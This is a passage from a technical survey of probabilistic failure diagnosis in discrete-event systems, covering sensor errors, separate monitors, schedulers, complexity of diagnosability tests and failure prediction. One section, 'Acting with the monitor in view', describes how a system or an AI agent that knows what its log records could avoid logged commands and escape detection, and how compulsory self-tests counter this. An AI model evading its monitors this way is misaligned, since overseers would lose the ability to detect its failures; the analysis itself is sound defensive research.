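Thorsley and colleagues chose an example where it does not. Their machine behaves like the running example until its first "b". It then emits exactly one more "b" and returns to the starting state, where it may become a permanently healthy-looking machine or fail again. With perfect sensors, the first "b" reveals the failure. With the faulty sensor, both "b"s go unreported with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In half of those cases, the machine then emits "a" forever and leaves no further evidence of its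 failure. In the other half it fails again and the sensor gets two more chances. If x is the probability that the monitor never detects the failure, then

$$x = 0.04 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x\right),$$

which gives x = 1/49, or about 2%. Detection no longer has probability one, so the machine is not A-diagnosable. It is not AA-diagnosable either, because on an endless string of "a"s the posterior settles at 1/50. Thorsley and colleagues reach both conclusions with the diagnoser. For the second they use the 2005 condition for AA-diagnosability as if it were necessary as well as sufficient, which Haddad's system contradicts, but for this machine the conclusion is correct.

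Missed events also create hidden cycles, which the earlier theory excluded. This machine can fail, emit two "b"s that the sensor misses, and return to the start without sending the monitor a signal. One pass through this loop has probability 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000, so a long series of passes is very unlikely. Thorsley and colleagues therefore allow hidden cycles and add up the probabilities of all the hidden paths by solving a system of linear equations.

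In both examples the sensor always reports "a" correctly, so a reported "b" still proves a failure. If a healthy system in the running example also produces a "b" once in a thousand steps, either because it emits one or because the sensor misreports an "a", then it can produce any string that a failed system can, and the belief set stays at {H, F} forever. The probability of certain detection, which was one, is now zero at every delay, and it would be zero even if the rate were one in a billion.

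After "ab", the posterior is now 0.989 instead of 1, and a second "b" raises it to 0.9999. The system is still AA-diagnosable, because failed systems produce "b" a hundred times as often as healthy ones. However, the monitor may now have to revise a detection, which it never has to do when the posterior is 1. If 44 "a"s follow "ab", for example, the posterior falls to about 0.48.

A-diagnosability thus tolerates a sensor that often misses the telltale signal, provided the signal keeps recurring, but not one that falsely reports it even once in a billion steps. The modeller has to claim that healthy systems never produce certain observations, and testing can't establish this. If a healthy system produced "b" at a rate of one in a million steps, a million-step test would have a 37% chance of showing none. The modeller needs other support for the claim, such as a physical law or a proof about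 the code.

### Monitors with separate views

A large system may have several monitors, each with its own sensors. In 2006 Liu and colleagues extended A-diagnosability to monitors that do not share their observations, and called the extended property codiagnosability. It requires that, for every failure, at least one monitor's chance of missing it goes to zero. Again, for each tolerance, the same delay must work for all failures.

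In their example, the system takes one of three branches: it fails immediately, performs a hidden event d and then fails, or performs a harmless hidden event. On each failed branch, it emits "a"s until it emits a single telltale symbol, then emits "a" forever. Monitor 1 receives "a" and "b", and monitor 2 receives "a" and "c".

| Branch | Next symbol, until the telltale | Monitor 1 misses it after n steps | Monitor 2 misses it after n steps |
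|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate failure | "a" (0.8) or "b" (0.2) | with probability 0.8ⁿ | always |
| d, then failure | "a" (0.7) or "c" (0.3) | always | with probability 0.7ⁿ |
| No failure | always "a" | no failure to detect | no failure to detect |

Monitor 1 has a 99% chance of detecting an immediate failure within 21 steps, and monitor 2 has the same chance of detecting a failure that follows d within 13 steps. One of the two will therefore detect any failure with probability one, so the system is codiagnosable. It is not A-diagnosable for either monitor alone. To show this for monitor 1, Liu and colleagues cite a single continuation of the branch with d, which has probability 0.21 and which the monitor cannot recognise. In fact, monitor 1 cannot recognise any continuation of that branch, because it never receives the "c" and receives only a string of "a"s that a healthy system could also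 have produced.

Because both monitors are sound, the operator can combine them by acting as soon as either raises an alarm, and the combination never gives a false alarm. By contrast, each added monitor that tolerates a small chance of error creates more opportunities for false alarms.

For each failure, the definition requires a single monitor that is reliable whatever the system does next. Suppose that a healthy system emits only "a", while a failed one emits either "b" or "c" with equal probability, followed by "a" forever. One monitor can recognize the failure only from "b", and the other only from "c". An operator who listens to both always learns of the failure immediately, but each monitor has a 50% chance of missing it, and that chance doesn't shrink with time. The system is therefore not codiagnosable under the formula of Liu and colleagues.

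A single observer with all the signals can also detect some failures that separate monitors cannot. For example, suppose a healthy system emits "b", then "c", then "a" forever, and a failed one emits "c" before "b". Monitor 1 receives "b" followed by "a"s in both cases, and monitor 2 receives "c" followed by "a"s. An observer who receives all three symbols in order knows after the first one whether the system has failed. Combining the two monitors' logs afterwards would reveal the failure only if they recorded when each event happened, because the order of "b" and "c" is the only evidence of it.

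## Systems that make choices and what the observer knows, 2013

A Markov model needs a probability for every step, but sometimes nobody can supply one. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) describes an aeroplane on its final approach while a maintenance vehicle waits near the runway. Engineers can measure how often the plane's perception software misplaces the vehicle, so they can assign probabilities to those errors. They have no data on whether the driver will cross, so they can only list the driver's possible actions.

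Huang's 2013 paper extended diagnosability to systems where some steps are choices and others happen by chance. It also stated each guarantee as a claim about what an observer knows.

### Choices, chance and schedulers

In Huang's model, one or more events are possible in each state. One of them happens, but the model assigns no probabilities to them. The event then leads to a state drawn from a known probability distribution. Because only the next state is random, the modeller represents a random failure by letting the system move at random into a state where f is the only possible event.

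A failure in such a model has no probability until a scheduler settles the choices. A scheduler is a rule that takes the run so far and returns the next event. Under a fixed scheduler, the probability of a finite run is again the product of the probabilities of its steps, but another scheduler may give the same run a different probability. *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries* (Halpern and Tuttle, 1993) had brought these subjects together twenty years earlier.

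A scheduler is only a mathematical device, not a component that plans. It can represent a driver's decisions, the order in which a computer runs its processes, or ignorance. Huang and Luo (2013) remark in *A logic of Probabilistic Knowledge and Strategy* that a choice may stand for a probability distribution that one of the players does not know.

### Four guarantees as statements about knowledge

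Huang uses two observers. Observer B is the monitor, which receives only the observable events. Observer A receives every event, including the failure, and is used only to express facts about the system from the outside.

Both observers have perfect recall, and the monitor can count steps because each hidden step appears as a blank. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, by Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, defines both properties exactly.

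The formulas use the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually") and K ("knows") from Bollig's notation, with a subscript naming the observer. Huang writes p_f for "a failure has occurred". Pr_B^{≥1} means that the monitor assigns probability one to a statement under every scheduler that could have produced its observations, and Pr_A^{≥1} means the same for observer A.

| Guarantee | Formula | Read aloud |
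|---|---|---|
| L-diagnosability | $\mathsf{G}(p_f \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{K}_B\,p_f)$ | Once a failure has occurred, the monitor will at some point know it. |
| P-diagnosability | $\mathsf{G}(p_f \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{Pr}_B^{\geq 1}\,p_f)$ | Once a failure has occurred, the monitor will at some point give it probability one. |
| A-diagnosability | $\mathsf{G}(p_f \rightarrow \mathsf{Pr}_A^{\geq 1}(\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{K}_B\,p_f))$ | Once a failure has occurred, there is probability one that the monitor will at some point know it. |
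| AA-diagnosability | $\mathsf{G}(p_f \rightarrow \mathsf{Pr}_A^{\geq 1}(\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{Pr}_B^{\geq 1}\,p_f))$ | Once a failure has occurred, there is probability one that the monitor will at some point give it probability one. |

L-diagnosability can be relaxed in two separate ways. Putting Pr_A in front of F changes which runs the guarantee must cover, because it may now ignore failed runs whose total probability is zero. Replacing K_B with Pr_B changes how sure the monitor must be, while every run still counts. A-diagnosability makes only the change to the runs, P-diagnosability makes only the change to the monitor's sureness, and AA-diagnosability makes both. L-diagnosability therefore implies the other three, and A and P each imply AA. (Huang also analysed how hard the properties are to test, though his claim of a polynomial-time test for A-diagnosability conflicts with the hardness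 result in *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018).)

### An alarm that is only a clock

A and P are incomparable, meaning that neither implies the other. Huang shows this with two small systems.

The system that is P-diagnosable but not A-diagnosable works in rounds. A healthy system starts each round by emitting "a". It then takes a hidden step, which is the failure event f with probability 0.1 and a harmless event with probability 0.9. After the harmless event, the system returns to its starting state. After f, it alternates forever between emitting "a" and taking a harmless hidden step.

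Every run of this system looks the same to the monitor, an "a" and a blank in endless alternation. The only thing that changes is the number of rounds. A system is still healthy after n rounds with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the posterior is

$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid n \text{ rounds}) = 1 - 0.9^n.$$

This is 0.1 after one round, 0.65 after ten and 0.99 after 44. It rises the same way on every run, so on every failed run it gets arbitrarily close to 1. Huang therefore counts the system as P-diagnosable. It is not A-diagnosable because the run that never fails produces the same observations, so the monitor is never certain whether the system has failed.

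Huang's other system is close to the running example, so we can use the running example here instead. We already know that it is A-diagnosable. But on the single run that fails and then emits "a" forever, the posterior falls towards 0. That run has probability zero, so it does not affect A-diagnosability, but it does prevent the running example from being P-diagnosable.

The posterior in the system with rounds is correct, but the monitor has not detected anything. If it raises an alarm when the posterior reaches 0.99, the alarm sounds in round 44 on every system, whether or not that system has failed. The alarm is 43 rounds late for a system that failed in round 1 and 16 rounds early for one that will fail in round 60. A timer with no sensors would work just as well. The alarm amounts to a maintenance schedule, like replacing a part after a fixed number of hours.

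In Huang and Luo's logic, observers do not remember their past observations, and the probability they assign does not change with time. Such an observer sees an "a" or a blank. Without memory, it cannot count the rounds, and it has to take its probability of failure from an assumption made in advance.

A maintenance schedule is reliable only if it is based on an accurate failure rate. The table shows what happens if an engineer assumes a rate of 0.1 per round and sets the alarm for round 44, but the actual rate is different.

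| True failure rate per round | Systems that have failed by round 44 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 36% |
| 0.001 | 4% |
| 0 | none |

Further monitoring would never expose the mistake, because a system that cannot fail produces the same observations as one that fails in the first round. The engineer would have to open some of the machines to find it. In the running example, by contrast, a wrong failure rate cannot make a "b" misleading, because a healthy system never emits one.

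### Probability one at a finite time

Read literally, Huang's formula for P-diagnosability is false of the system he uses to illustrate it. The operator F requires the posterior to equal 1 at some point in the run, but in the example the posterior is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is below 1 for every n. Huang's argument uses the limit as the number of rounds grows, but the formula contains no limit.

Under the literal reading, P-diagnosability would be the same as L-diagnosability, and AA-diagnosability the same as A-diagnosability. Suppose that some failure-free run matches what the monitor has seen so far. Some scheduler picks exactly the events of that run, and under this scheduler the run has positive probability because it consists of finitely many possible steps. The posterior probability of failure under this scheduler is then less than 1. So the probability of failure can be 1 under all schedulers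 only if no failure-free run matches what the monitor has seen, in which case the monitor is certain that a failure has occurred.

Huang is right that certainty and probability one differ in general, as they do for statements about the endless future. In the running example, "this failed system will emit 'b' some day" has probability one, although one run makes it false. But whether a failure has already occurred depends only on the finite past.

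The repair is to use thresholds. A system is P-diagnosable in the repaired sense if, for every threshold α < 1,

$$\mathsf{G}\,(p_f \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{Pr}_B^{> \alpha}\,p_f).$$

Each threshold may have its own waiting time. The system with rounds now qualifies, since its posterior passes 0.9 in round 22, 0.99 in round 44 and 0.999 in round 66. The running example still fails, because the posterior never exceeds 0.5 on the run of endless "a"s. The proof that A and P are incomparable therefore still holds. The same change repairs AA-diagnosability, which Thorsley and colleagues already stated with thresholds in 2008.

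One could instead require the posterior to tend to 1. Lefaucheux, who calls AA-diagnosability "often misunderstood", proves that the two versions are equivalent for Markov chains. They could differ only on observations where the posterior passes every threshold at some time but does not settle at 1. Whenever the posterior passes 1 − ε, healthy runs make up less than a fraction ε of the runs that match the observations so far. Since this holds for every ε, the healthy runs with such observations have total probability zero. But a posterior that does not settle at 1 must drop below some fixed level again and again, and each time healthy runs must make up at least a fixed fraction of the matching runs. The failed runs with such observations must therefore have total probability zero as well.

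### What a scheduler does to the running example

Now let the failed system in the running example choose between two options at every step. The safe option always emits "a". The risky option emits "b" with probability 0.1 and "a" with probability 0.9, as before. A healthy system still emits only "a". The probability that the monitor ever detects the failure depends on the scheduler:

| How the failed system chooses | Probability of detection | Average wait |
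|---|---|---|
| Risky at every step | 1 | 10 steps |
| Risky at every hundredth step | 1 | 1,000 steps |
| Risky for seven steps, then always safe | 0.52 | – |
| Always safe | 0 | – |

The same system with the same sensors can have any detection probability from zero to one, depending on the scheduler. A claim that the monitor detects failures with probability one is incomplete unless it specifies which schedulers it covers. Huang's formulas cover all schedulers, so this system is not A-diagnosable.

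The earlier proof of detection with probability one required the chance of detection in every k steps to be at least some p > 0. When the system makes choices, the same p must hold for every scheduler. We can check whether such a p exists by working backwards from detection. Among all pairs of a failed state and a belief set, we first mark those in which the monitor is already certain. We then mark every pair from which each available option has some chance of leading to a marked pair, and repeat this step until no new pairs are marked.

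If a pair that the system can reach remains unmarked, it has an option that leads only to other unmarked pairs. From there, a scheduler that always takes such options is certain to avoid detection forever. If every reachable pair is marked, the system has some chance of moving one stage closer to detection at every step, whatever the scheduler does. A finite model has finitely many pairs, so the same k and p work for all schedulers, and the earlier proof still applies. So in a finite model, either some scheduler can avoid detection with certainty after some failure, or every scheduler leads to detection with probability one and, for any given tolerance, one delay suffices for all schedulers.

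In the modified running example, the failed state F with the belief set {H, F} stays unmarked because of the safe option. If we add a fairness assumption, for example that the failed system takes the risky option infinitely often, detection has probability one under every scheduler that remains. But there is no common delay, because a scheduler can satisfy the assumption and still take the safe option for the first million steps. A stronger rule, that the system must take the risky option at least once in every ten steps, gives a common delay. After 440 steps the system has taken the risky option at least 44 times, and the chance that it has stayed undetected is below 1%.

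### What the scheduler can see

Huang's scheduler bases each choice on the whole run so far, including hidden events and states. *From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability* (2026) uses a weaker scheduler, which assigns an action to each history of observations. Whether a guarantee holds can depend on which type of scheduler is used.

Suppose that a failed machine has a flaw that moves at random between two parts at every step. At each step, a scheduler chooses which part the machine uses. The machine emits "b" if it uses the flawed part and "a" otherwise, while a healthy machine always emits "a". A scheduler that sees where the flaw is will always pick the other part, so the monitor never detects the failure. A scheduler that sees only the past output has to guess and picks the flawed part half the time, so the chance of escaping detection for n steps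 is 1/2ⁿ, which is below 1% after seven steps.

Even Huang's scheduler can use only information about what has already happened, which includes where the flaw is now but not the result of a future random step. If the failed system in the running example had only the risky option, no scheduler could change the 10% chance of a "b".

Choices also complicate the monitor's own calculation. Suppose that the first step of the running example, f or u, is a choice instead of a coin toss, as in Huang's version. After the observation "aaa", the posterior probability of failure is 1 under the scheduler that picks f and 0 under the one that picks u. Huang's monitor raises an alarm only if the failure has a high probability under every scheduler, so it stays silent until it receives a "b". For the aeroplane, the monitor of Junges and colleagues instead reports the highest risk under any scheduler. In this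 example, it would report a probability of 1 after "aaa", even if the system is healthy. Their rule accepts more false alarms than Huang's in order to miss fewer dangers, which makes sense for a landing, where an unnecessary second approach is much less serious than a collision.

Computing that worst case can require a lot of computation. If a model contains only choices, the monitor needs one belief set, and if it contains only chance, the monitor needs one probability distribution over states. Junges and colleagues show that if the model contains both, a monitor that updates its estimate step by step has to keep a set of distributions, which can grow exponentially. They avoid this by unrolling the model to the length of the observation and computing the worst-case risk directly, which takes polynomial time.

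### Acting with the monitor in view

A scheduler that sees the whole run also sees everything the monitor has received, so it can compute the monitor's belief set at every step and pick whichever event keeps a healthy state in it. The condition "for every scheduler" therefore includes a system that knows how its monitor works and acts to avoid an alarm. The guarantee does not depend on whether the system has this aim. If no scheduler can escape detection, even a system that tries to will be detected, but if some scheduler can, a system might escape by accident.

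Guarantees based on measured frequencies can fail when a system chooses its actions. Suppose that engineers test many failed systems, find that they emit "b" at 10% of steps, and build a Markov model that gives a 99% chance of detection within 44 steps. If the systems could have played safe, the 10% reflects their choices during the tests as much as their abilities. An AI agent that can tell which of its commands a log records, and that avoids those commands after a failure, behaves like the always-safe scheduler, so the 10% no longer applies to it. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem, because they would only make the estimate more precise.

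The monitor's designer can take this choice away from the system. If the monitor controls when the risky step runs, for instance as a compulsory self-test, then detection again has probability one, whatever the system does between runs. Designers can also help the monitor from inside the system, with the controllers that Lefaucheux studies. Both remedies work only if some action gives different results in a failed system and a healthy one.

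*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) makes this requirement exact. It measures how well observations separate two states by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any set of observations. It takes the highest value that any probing strategy can reach within a given number of observations. In the original running example, the distance between F and H after n steps is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, because a failed system emits at least one "b" with that probability and a healthy one never does. In Huang's system with rounds, the distance between a failed and a healthy system in the same round is 0 and stays 0. The probability of an alarm can be higher on a failed system than on a healthy one by at most this distance, so the clock sounds equally often on both.

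If the distance is 0 under every probing strategy, no monitor can help, however long it watches. The paper points out that such a system may still be safe to operate. Its designers may be able to prove that it never reaches the dangerous state, or they may permit only actions that are safe in both of the states the monitor cannot tell apart. For example, a pilot who cannot find out whether the vehicle will cross the runway can still abort the landing.

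## Corrected tests for diagnosability, 2011 to 2014

Before relying on a monitor to detect failures with probability one, an engineer must check that the model is A-diagnosable. The 2005 test of Thorsley and Teneketzis uses the diagnoser, which can be exponentially larger than the model. The twin construction had already avoided this exponential growth for L-diagnosability, and three tests published between 2011 and 2013 were meant to avoid it for A-diagnosability too. At least two of them are wrong, and an efficient test probably does not exist.

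### Three classes of problems

Computer scientists classify problems by the time or memory an algorithm needs to solve them. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. It is in NL if an algorithm that may choose its next step by guessing can solve it while storing only a fixed number of positions in the input. It is in PSPACE if some algorithm solves it using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, with no limit on running time.

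Polynomial time contains NL, and PSPACE contains polynomial time. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than polynomial time, but nearly all computer scientists believe it is. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

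L-diagnosability is NL-complete, and Huang shows that this remains true for systems that make choices. A search through the twin construction only has to store the current pair of states and one earlier pair to detect when it has closed a cycle.

### The polynomial tests

*A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of stochastic discrete event systems* (2011), by Luo, Sun and Li, gave the first of the three tests. According to Huang, the test searches the twin construction for single cycles with probability one and for sets of cycles whose probabilities add up to one. He called the claim that one can find such sets in polynomial time "dubious". The search seemed to him to need belief sets, which would raise the problem's complexity to PSPACE.

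In *Polynomial Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2013), Chen and Kumar offered polynomial tests for both A-diagnosability and AA-diagnosability. They had published a conference paper of the same name in 2012.

Huang's own test also begins with the twin construction. It deletes every step in which the second copy fails and keeps the first copy's probabilities. It then looks for end components, which are sets of pairs in which some scheduler can keep the construction forever, with a path from each pair to every other pair in the set. If the first copy can fail and then reach an end component, the test classifies the system as not A-diagnosable. Huang concluded that A-diagnosability is complete for polynomial time.

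In 2014, Bertrand and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for Markov models. They also stated that Chen and Kumar's algorithm for A-diagnosability is wrong, and identified the mistake in a companion research report. Chen and Kumar then revised their algorithms with Keroglou and Hadjicostis. Their *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* also proves that A-diagnosability is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. No polynomial-time test therefore exists unless PSPACE equals polynomial time.

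### Why pairs of runs are not enough

A small machine illustrates the general difficulty with comparing runs in pairs, though not the particular mistake in Chen and Kumar's algorithm. Its first step is hidden and is a failure with probability 1/2. A failed machine stays in state F and emits "a" or "b" with equal probability at each step. A healthy machine also emits random letters, but its current state determines the next one. It emits only "a" in state Ha and only "b" in state Hb, and after each letter it moves to one of these two states at random.

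Both branches produce completely random strings, so the observations contain no information about the failure. The posterior stays at 1/2 forever, and the belief set is {F, Ha, Hb} after every observation.

With probability one, a failed run eventually disagrees with a single healthy run chosen in advance. At each step the healthy run's letter is already fixed, and the failed run emits the other letter half the time. The two runs therefore still agree after n letters with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten letters.

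The same is true of the running example, where a failed run agrees with the healthy run for n steps with probability 0.9ⁿ. In that example, a disagreement reveals the failure because the healthy branch can produce only one string. In the new machine, a disagreement rules out only one of the healthy branch's 2ⁿ runs of n letters. The branch has one run for each possible string, so some healthy run always matches the failed machine's output.

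L-diagnosability avoids this difficulty because one failed run and one healthy run that matches it forever are enough to refute it. Refuting A-diagnosability requires a set of failed runs with positive total probability, and each may need a different healthy run to match it. For this machine, following F together with both Ha and Hb would be enough, but larger machines need larger groups, up to the whole belief set.

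### Checking Huang's theorem

Huang's theorem covers models with choices, whereas the hardness result covers Markov models. The two conflict because his kind of model can represent a Markov model. In his models, the event is a choice and only the next state is random. To represent a state that emits "a" or "b" at random, we give it a hidden step to one of two intermediate states, chosen at random. The first allows only "a" and the second only "b". If we do this for every transition, each state has exactly one possible event, leaving the scheduler no choices, and all probabilities stay the same. This adds only one state per transition.

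The two kinds of monitor differ only in that Huang's sees a blank for every hidden step, so it can count these steps, which sometimes makes a failure easier to detect. The hardness proof still applies, because it can use systems whose failed and healthy branches take their hidden steps at the same times, so the blanks do not help distinguish the branches. Huang's polynomial-time test can therefore be correct only if PSPACE equals polynomial time.

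The test also fails on the machine with random letters. In Huang's kind of model, a failed machine's state must also determine the letter it emits next, so F becomes two states, Fa and Fb, and the failed branch is an exact copy of the healthy one. If the two copies in the twin construction start in (Fa, Ha), both emit "a" and then each moves at random, leading to (Fa, Ha), (Fa, Hb), (Fb, Ha) or (Fb, Hb). In (Fa, Hb) and (Fb, Ha) the copies can't emit the same letter, so these pairs are dead ends. No scheduler can avoid them, because the moves are random. The construction therefore has no end component after a failure, and the test classifies the machine as A-diagnosable even though its failure leaves no trace.

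Counting dead ends as end components would not fix the test, because the test would then wrongly reject the running example. That example also has a dead end, which occurs when the failed copy is about to emit "b" and the healthy copy can only emit "a".

### A correct test and its cost

Haddad (2026), in *Semantical and Algorithmic Features of Diagnosis and Prediction*, gives a test that replaces the single healthy run with a set of healthy states. Like the 2005 test, it pairs the system's actual state q with the belief set, but it keeps only the healthy states in that set, called U. When U is empty, the monitor's observations show that a failure has occurred. The system is not A-diagnosable exactly when it can reach a pair in which q is a failed state and U can never become empty.

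In the machine with random letters, the pair (F, {Ha, Hb}) leads only back to itself, so the machine fails the test.

The number of pairs can be exponential in the size of the model, but the test does not have to store them all. A single pair takes little memory, since one bit per healthy state is enough to record U. Haddad searches the pairs using Savitch's theorem. To check whether pair x can reach pair y in at most 1,024 steps, the algorithm tries every pair z as a halfway point and checks whether x can reach z, and z can reach y, in at most 512 steps each. It splits each of these checks in the same way, down to single steps. It has to store only one halfway point at a time for each level of splitting, and there are ten levels in this example. The algorithm may repeat the same work an enormous number of times, but it uses little enough memory to put A-diagnosability in PSPACE.

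For the other direction, Bertrand and colleagues start by asking whether a finite automaton has some string v after which it accepts every possible continuation. They show that this question is PSPACE-hard even for automata that reject a string only when they have no transition for its next letter. Haddad turns it into a question about diagnosis with a small construction, in which the system emits one letter and then either behaves like the automaton, with only healthy states, or enters a failed state that can emit any string.

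A failed run remains ambiguous as long as the automaton could have produced the same string. If there is a string v as described, a failed system emits v with positive probability, after which the monitor can never detect the failure. If there is no such string, detection always remains possible and therefore has probability one. So a test for A-diagnosability can also be used to answer the question about the automaton.

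These results describe the worst case. Bazille and colleagues point out that the worst case may not be typical, and report exponential savings on some systems.

### Detecting failures and clearing healthy systems

A-diagnosability only requires the monitor to recognise failed systems, but an operator may also want confirmation that a healthy system is healthy. Bertrand and colleagues define four guarantees that distinguish these two requirements. The first letter of each guarantee's name indicates whether it concerns finite observations (F) or infinite ones (I), and the second indicates whether it covers only faulty runs (F) or all runs (A).

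| Guarantee | Requirement | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| FF | The probability that the system has failed and its first n observations are ambiguous tends to 0 as n grows. | Holds |
| FA | The probability that the first n observations are ambiguous tends to 0 as n grows. | Does not hold |
| IF | The probability that the system fails and its whole infinite observation is ambiguous is 0. | Holds |
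| IA | The probability that the whole infinite observation is ambiguous is 0. | Does not hold |

In the running example, the monitor detects every failure with probability one, but it can never confirm that a healthy system is healthy. The healthy branch has probability 1/2, and its observations stay ambiguous at every length. Even the complete infinite observation would be ambiguous, because one failed run, which has probability zero, also emits "a" forever.

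The guarantees imply one another as follows:

$$\begin{array}{ccc} \text{FA} & \Rightarrow & \text{FF} \\ \Downarrow & & \Updownarrow \\ \text{IA} & \Rightarrow & \text{IF} \end{array}$$

The upward arrow from IF to FF requires that each state has only finitely many possible next steps. In Haddad's counterexample, a healthy system picks any whole number at the start, emits that many "a"s and then emits "b" forever, while a failed system emits "a" forever. Every finite string of "a"s is ambiguous, so no monitor ever detects the failure, yet the infinite string can only come from a failed system. This cannot happen in a finite model, where FF and IF both coincide with A-diagnosability. Finite models therefore have three different guarantees, and testing for any of them is PSPACE-complete.

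IA and FA differ even in finite models. The three-state machine described earlier emits "a" while healthy and, after a silent failure, emits one more "a" and then "c" forever. Suppose we receive, with probability 1/2, a version of this machine that cannot fail and emits only "a". After any number of "a"s, the machine might have failed just before the last one, so FA does not hold. But a machine emits only one "a" after failing, so an endless string of "a"s must come from a healthy machine, and IA holds. Bertrand and colleagues use a similar machine to show that the two guarantees differ.

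IA is useful in practice because the monitor can certify that the machine was healthy earlier in the run. After "aaa", it cannot rule out that the machine has just failed, but it can confirm that the machine was still healthy after the second "a". As the run continues, the monitor can certify more of it.

To do this in general, the monitor keeps three sets of states. U contains the healthy states that the system could be in, W contains the failed states that it could be in because of an older failure, and V contains those that it could be in because of a more recent one. When the observations have ruled out every state in W, the monitor can certify that none of the older failures happened. It then moves the contents of V into W and repeats the process.

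For the machine above, the first "a" puts the failed state in W. The second "a" removes it, because that state can only emit "c". But the machine may have failed again, so the same state enters V. The third "a" makes the monitor check this newer possible failure, and the fourth rules it out. In the running example, by contrast, F enters W after the first "a" and stays there through every later "a", so the monitor never certifies anything.

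### How much the monitor has to remember

An earlier example had 32 states and more than a billion belief sets, but the monitor could ignore nearly all of them and wait for a "c". Bertrand and colleagues give a machine for which this shortcut does not work. While it is healthy, it emits "a"s and "b"s in any order. At some point it either fails silently and emits an "a", or stays healthy and emits a "b". In both cases it then emits n − 1 more "a"s and "b"s in any order, followed by "c" forever. When the first "c" arrives, the only evidence of whether the machine failed is the letter n places earlier, and nothing distinguished that letter from the others when it was emitted.

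The monitor therefore has to remember the last n letters at all times. If it had fewer than 2ⁿ memory states, two different strings of n letters would leave it in the same state. Appending the same letters to both strings can put a position where they differ n places before the "c". One string then comes from a failed system and the other from a healthy one, but the monitor responds to both in the same way, so it either gives a false alarm or misses the failure.

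The model has 2n + 2 states. With n = 30, it has 62 states, and the monitor needs more than a billion states to remember thirty letters, though storing those letters takes only 30 bits.

The upper bound is similar. For the guarantee IA, Bertrand and colleagues construct a monitor with at most

$$2^{n_c} \cdot 3^{n_f}$$

memory states, where n_c is the number of healthy states in the model and n_f the number of failed ones. The base is 2 for a healthy state because it is either in U or not, and 3 for a failed state because it is in V, in W or in neither. A model with 100 states of each kind would need at most 259 bits.

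### Systems built from modules

To avoid listing all the combined states of a large system, engineers often describe it as a set of modules that run together and share some events. Masopust and Yin prove that testing such a system for A-diagnosability is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Such problems provably have no algorithm that runs in polynomial time or with polynomial memory. This is a stronger negative result than PSPACE-completeness, which rules out polynomial-time algorithms only under an unproved assumption.

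As part of the proof, Masopust and Yin construct n modules with six states each that together count in binary from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 through shared hidden events. Thirty such modules can count past a billion, even though they have only 180 separate states in total.

The complexity falls to PSPACE if the monitor observes every event that modules share. It can then keep a separate belief set for each module, which would take 100 bits in total for ten modules with ten states each. If modules share hidden events, their states can depend on each other. For example, the monitor may know that two modules either both took a hidden step or both did not, which it cannot express with one set per module. It may need a belief set over all ten billion combinations of states, which would take ten billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. Logging every interaction between modules therefore makes the guarantee easier to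 check, besides giving the monitor more evidence.

Even L-diagnosability becomes PSPACE-complete for systems built from modules, although for a single list of states it is the easy case.

### Predicting a failure

Some monitors could raise the alarm before a failure happens. Bertrand and colleagues call a system k-predictable if the monitor can determine, at least k observations before any failure, that a failure will occur with probability one. A stricter version requires the failure to occur on every possible continuation.

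In their example, the machine first emits "a" or "b" with equal probability. After an "a" it emits only "a" and never fails. After a "b" it emits another "b" or a "c" at each step, and once it has emitted "c" it fails. After "bbc" failure is inevitable. After "bb" failure has probability one, since only an endless string of "b"s would avoid it. Before the first letter, the machine has an even chance of never failing. Since a run can fail right after "bc", the monitor can guarantee at most one observation's notice if probability one is enough, and none if failure must be certain.

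Predictability is harder to achieve than diagnosability but much easier to test. The running example is A-diagnosable but unpredictable, because the failure comes before the first observation. Bertrand and colleagues show that testing predictability is NL-complete, even for Markov models, so comparing pairs of runs is enough.

Under Haddad's criterion, a system is not k-predictable exactly when there are two healthy runs with the same observation, one of which can fail within the next k steps while the other can reach a part of the model where the system stays healthy forever. A monitor that predicted failure on the first run would also have to predict it on the second, where it would have a positive probability of being wrong.

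The two runs have to look alike only up to the moment of prediction. After that, the second run needs a healthy future but does not have to match the first. For detection, some healthy run must also match everything the failed system emits afterwards, and as the machine with random letters shows, this can require a different healthy run for each string. The monitor that makes the predictions may still need exponentially many memory states, because it has to track everything the system could be doing.

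Bertrand and colleagues also combine the two tasks in what they call prediagnosis, where an alarm means that a failure has happened or is bound to happen. Suppose a machine either emits "b" forever, fails silently and then emits "a" forever, or emits a single "a", then fails and continues with "a". An ordinary sound monitor has to wait for the second "a", because the machine may not have failed when it emits the first. A prediagnosis monitor can raise the alarm at the first "a", because by then the failure has either happened or become unavoidable. Testing whether such a monitor exists is again PSPACE-complete, since some of the failures it must report have already happened.

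## Alarms allowed a small chance of error, 2015 to 2018

Suppose a healthy system emits "b" with probability 0.1 at each step, a failed one emits it with probability 0.3, and both emit "a" otherwise. As in the running example, the first step is hidden and is a failure with probability 1/2. No observation is conclusive, so a sound monitor never raises an alarm, as on Haddad's system. Yet almost anyone would suspect a failure after seeing thirty "b"s among a hundred symbols, since a healthy system emits about ten.

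A monitor that is allowed to be wrong occasionally can raise an alarm when a failed system would produce the observation much more often than a healthy one, even if a healthy system could also have produced it.

### Adding up the evidence

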